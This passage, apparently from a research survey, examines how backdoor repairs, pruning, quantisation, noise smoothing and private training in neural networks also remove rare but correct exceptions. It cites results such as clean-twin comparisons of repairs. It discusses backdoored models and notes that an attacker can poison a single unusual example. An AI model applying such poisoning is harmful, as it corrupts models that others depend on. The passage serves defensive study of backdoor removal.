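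Feldman also worked out a more realistic case, with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the one-offs has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

The theorem covers any procedure that turns training data into a model, including training followed by smoothing, as long as the smoother uses no additional labelled data. It also applies to some mislabelled examples. If a mislabelled example belongs to a common kind, the learner can infer the right label from the other examples. If it is the only one of its kind, the learner does best to fit the given label, provided that label is more likely to be right than any other. An attacker can exploit this by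 poisoning a single unusual example.

The loss of accuracy in Feldman's model depends on the assumption that a learner can't work out a rare kind's label from other kinds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that memorisation is necessary in some settings, but says it is unclear how closely those settings resemble typical datasets. But memorisation may also have benefits that Feldman's model leaves out. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that it can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

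### Input noise and small regions

Voting over noisy copies of an input is most likely to remove answers that a model gives only in a small, enclosed region. Suppose a classifier gives a special answer to every 32-by-32 colour image within a distance of 13 of one particular image, and the ordinary answer everywhere else. A white 3-by-3 patch can move an image less than half that far. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves each copy by about 13.9 (0.25 × √3,072), so practically every copy lands outside the region and the special answer gets almost no votes. If the ordinary answer lay only on one side, beyond a flat boundary 13 away, the same noise would almost never push a copy across, because it moves each copy by only about 0.25 in any given direction.

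Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues analysed this shrinking in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) and measured its effect on CIFAR-10. They trained networks on noisy images and smoothed them with the same amount of noise. At σ = 0.12, accuracy was 68% on the worst class and 93% on the best. At σ = 1, it was 21% and 73%, so the gap doubled. Networks trained without noise did much worse. On ImageNet, smoothing at σ = 0.25 cut their median accuracy across classes from 78% to 10%, while the best class still reached 82%.

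These early results show that average accuracy hides uneven losses, but they don't show that rare cases lose most, because the ten CIFAR-10 classes are equally common. Defenders still have reason to worry that noise could remove a wanted exception and leave a backdoor. Backdoors taught with many varied examples often respond over a broad region of inputs and survive noise, whereas an exception learned from one example may occupy a much smaller region. None of these experiments compared the two directly.

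### Pruning and rounding

Several repairs delete weights or change them slightly. Engineers also do this to make networks smaller. Pruning deletes weights, and *quantisation* stores each weight with fewer digits. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested whether each ImageNet class lost more or less accuracy than the average. They also counted the test images whose most common label across the networks changed after pruning.

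| Weights deleted (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Classes with an unusual change (of 1,000) | Images whose usual label changed (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.7 | – | – |
| 30 | 76.5 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50 | 75.9 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70 | 75.0 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90 | 72.6 | 637 | 5,136 |

The test for an unusual change had a 5% false-alarm rate, so it would flag about 50 classes by chance. The 68 classes flagged at 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence, but the 637 flagged at 90% are far more than chance would produce. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated. The mildest form of quantisation affected 58 classes, and the harshest affected 119.

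The images whose classification changed after pruning were unusually difficult. Unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images and 9% of the others. Some of the answers that pruning removed were therefore probably not worth keeping, but the method could not distinguish them from the correct ones.

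Later work on language models also found that pruning can badly damage factual recall. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* tested a standard method that removed about 42% of the weights of Qwen3-8B.

The model's score on FreebaseQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 50.6% to 1.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25%, it fell from 77.4% to 36.3%. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) proposes a more selective method, which removed a similar share of the weights but left the model with scores of 25.2% on FreebaseQA and 56.7% on MMLU.

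The evidence on rare facts is mixed. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small language models still wrote rare words after heavy quantisation but could no longer define them. But it also cites a study of three larger models and eleven compression methods in which the models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on questions about rare ones.

### Privacy noise and small groups

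Some certificates against poisoning use differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on the weights and adds noise. Feldman counts a label as memorised if a model is much more likely to give it when the example is in the training data than when it is not. Differential privacy limits this difference, so strong privacy rules out memorising individual labels.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested differentially private training on handwritten digits. They cut the number of training 8s from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. Accuracy on 8s was 97% with ordinary training and 77% with private training, while accuracy on 2s was 99% and 98%.

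A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Without a limit on each example's influence, an 8 would initially have changed the weights much more than other digits did. The limit therefore reduced the influence of the 8s most, and the noise could easily be larger than what remained. With the limit but no noise, accuracy on 8s was 93%.

Later studies found that group size is only part of the explanation. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one case in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 on a rare one. It also reports two datasets on which the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives three causes of unequal losses: a group's share of the data, the strength of its distinguishing features,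 and how much the limit reduces its influence.

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, repeated the comparison on six datasets. Private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. One of the four was a version of the digit test with about 90% of the 8s removed, so the study replicated the original finding. Choosing settings specifically for private training raised overall accuracy on every dataset but did not significantly narrow the gap on the digits.

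### Deleting weights that few inputs use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised content from a language model directly. Their method, developed at the AI company Goodfire, relies on how sharply the loss curves when the weights change. Each memorised example makes the loss curve sharply in some direction, but the direction usually differs between examples, so the directions that store memorised content look flat when curvature is averaged over the data. A direction with curvature 100 for one example in 10,000 and 0 for the rest has an average curvature of 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction that every example uses with curvature 1.

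To find the flat directions in a weight matrix W, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and calculated two averages:

A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ],

where a is the vector of activations entering W and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the average curvature in the direction uvᵀ is approximately λμ. They kept the directions with the largest products until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in three layers of OLMo-2-7B.

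The edited model reproduced 3.4% of a set of training passages word for word, down from 99.9%. The table shows the share of its original score that it kept on other tasks.

| Task | Share of original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

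Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by at most a few percentage points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original on naming a company's chief executive. The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate and comes from an earlier model. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

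The same kind of edit was almost entirely beneficial in an image classifier that had memorised random labels for 10% of its training images. After the edit, the classifier gave 3.5% of these images their random label, down from 82%, and 66.5% their true label, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The results differed because the classifier had memorised random labels, whereas many of the exceptions the language model had memorised were facts.

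Merullo and colleagues were not trying to remove backdoors, and their edit works in the opposite way to repairs that treat sharpness as the sign of a backdoor. But their edited model could still answer questions from a supplied text, which suggests that a defender could limit the damage by keeping important rare facts in a database and adding them to the prompt.

### The cost of repair on a clean twin

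Repair studies usually report how much clean accuracy a backdoored network loses when repaired. That figure includes both the loss from removing the backdoor and any damage the repair would do to a clean network. To measure the second part, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, paired each backdoored network with a *clean twin*, trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but almost no poisoned images, and applied the same repair to both. The twin's loss of accuracy is the *tare*, named after the weight of an empty container.

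The benchmark software did not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins trained on up to ten poisoned images out of 50,000. Xu and colleagues used a twin only if the trigger worked on less than 5% of images. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, for CIFAR-10 networks with a patch trigger. Fine-pruning deletes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the network, while SAU and I-BAU train it to resist adversarial changes to images.

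| Repair | Loss in backdoored network | Loss in clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

Fine-pruning appeared to improve the backdoored network slightly but harmed the clean one. A defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor needs the results for both networks, because the figure usually reported applies only to backdoored models.

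Averaged over the seven repairs, the backdoored networks lost 2.34 points and their twins lost 1.98. The backdoored networks started 2.06 points below their twins and finished 2.42 points below them. The experiment can't separate the effect of removing the backdoor from the lasting effect of the poisoning, so the loss caused by removal may be larger than the 0.36-point difference between the two averages.

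### How the setting changes the result

Some reported accuracy losses depended on a configuration error. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks, the software was set to first lower the learning rate after 100 passes through the data, but training stopped at 100, so the rate never dropped. This left the networks undertrained, and fine-tuning them on clean data raised their accuracy. It also raised the accuracy of their clean twins, so the gain did not come from removing a backdoor.

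Xu and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the schedules of two attacks. For WaNet, an attack that subtly warps images, three repairs raised the accuracy of twins by an average of 1.84 points with the faulty schedule and lowered it by 0.78 with a normal one. For the patch attack, they raised it by 2.08 points with the faulty schedule and lowered it by 0.50 with the normal one. Of 48 papers proposing defences, two had relied on the affected results to claim that their method did not reduce accuracy.

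The amount of clean data also matters. Networks with no backdoor lost 3.79 points after fine-pruning when the defender had 1% of the training data, and 0.28 when the defender had all of it. With fine-tuning at one learning rate, they lost only 0.28 points with 1% of the data, but the same method removed none of the ten backdoors in the matching test, so a small loss can mean that the repair did very little. With all the data, this fine-tuning removed all ten.

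Success in removing the backdoor varied just as much. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation removed the patch backdoor in all 33 runs with the normal schedule, but in only 15 of 33 with the faulty one. Against four other attacks, they succeeded in 1 of 69 runs. The attack and training recipe mattered far more than which of these three methods was used. The choice of method did matter when other methods were included, since SAU and I-BAU removed one of the four other backdoors in at least half of their runs.

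Xu and colleagues also ran an exploratory test on Qwen2.5-7B, with repair settings they don't consider suitable for real use. The repairs lowered the backdoored models' MMLU scores by an average of 11.5 points and their clean twins' scores by about 10.

### Missing tests of useful exceptions

Xu and colleagues' comparison with a clean twin does not by itself reveal lost exceptions, because it used average accuracy. With 10,000 test images, that average has a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points, which is far too large to show the loss of an exception that affects one image in 10,000.

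Useful exceptions are easier to test than unknown backdoors, because a defender can list many of them in advance. The defender can test the repaired model on 59 exceptions drawn at random from a long list that the model got right before the repair. If it still gets all 59 right, the defender can be 95% confident that it has lost fewer than 5% of the list. A random sample of ordinary inputs would need to contain about 59 million inputs to include 59 one-in-a-million cases on average.

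The studies of backdoor repair described here reported clean accuracy, general knowledge scores or helpfulness, but none gave separate results for rare facts, rare classes or irregular forms. The work on refusals is a partial exception. Refusals are unusual but wanted responses, and some repairs damaged them.

A suitable test would sort the exceptions by how often they appeared in training and compare each answer before and after the repair, because, as *Saying, Not Knowing* points out, opposing changes cancel in an average. The test should also include realistic tasks. The same paper cites a study in which Japanese performance fell by 1.7% on automatic benchmarks but by 16% when people judged the answers to realistic prompts.

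The most direct experiment would plant two special cases in one network, one harmful and one correct, with the same number of training examples and triggers of the same form. It would then measure how much of each survives the repair. A repair that uses only the network should, on average, weaken both equally. If the correct case survives more often, the difference must come from the clean data or other knowledge that the defender supplies.
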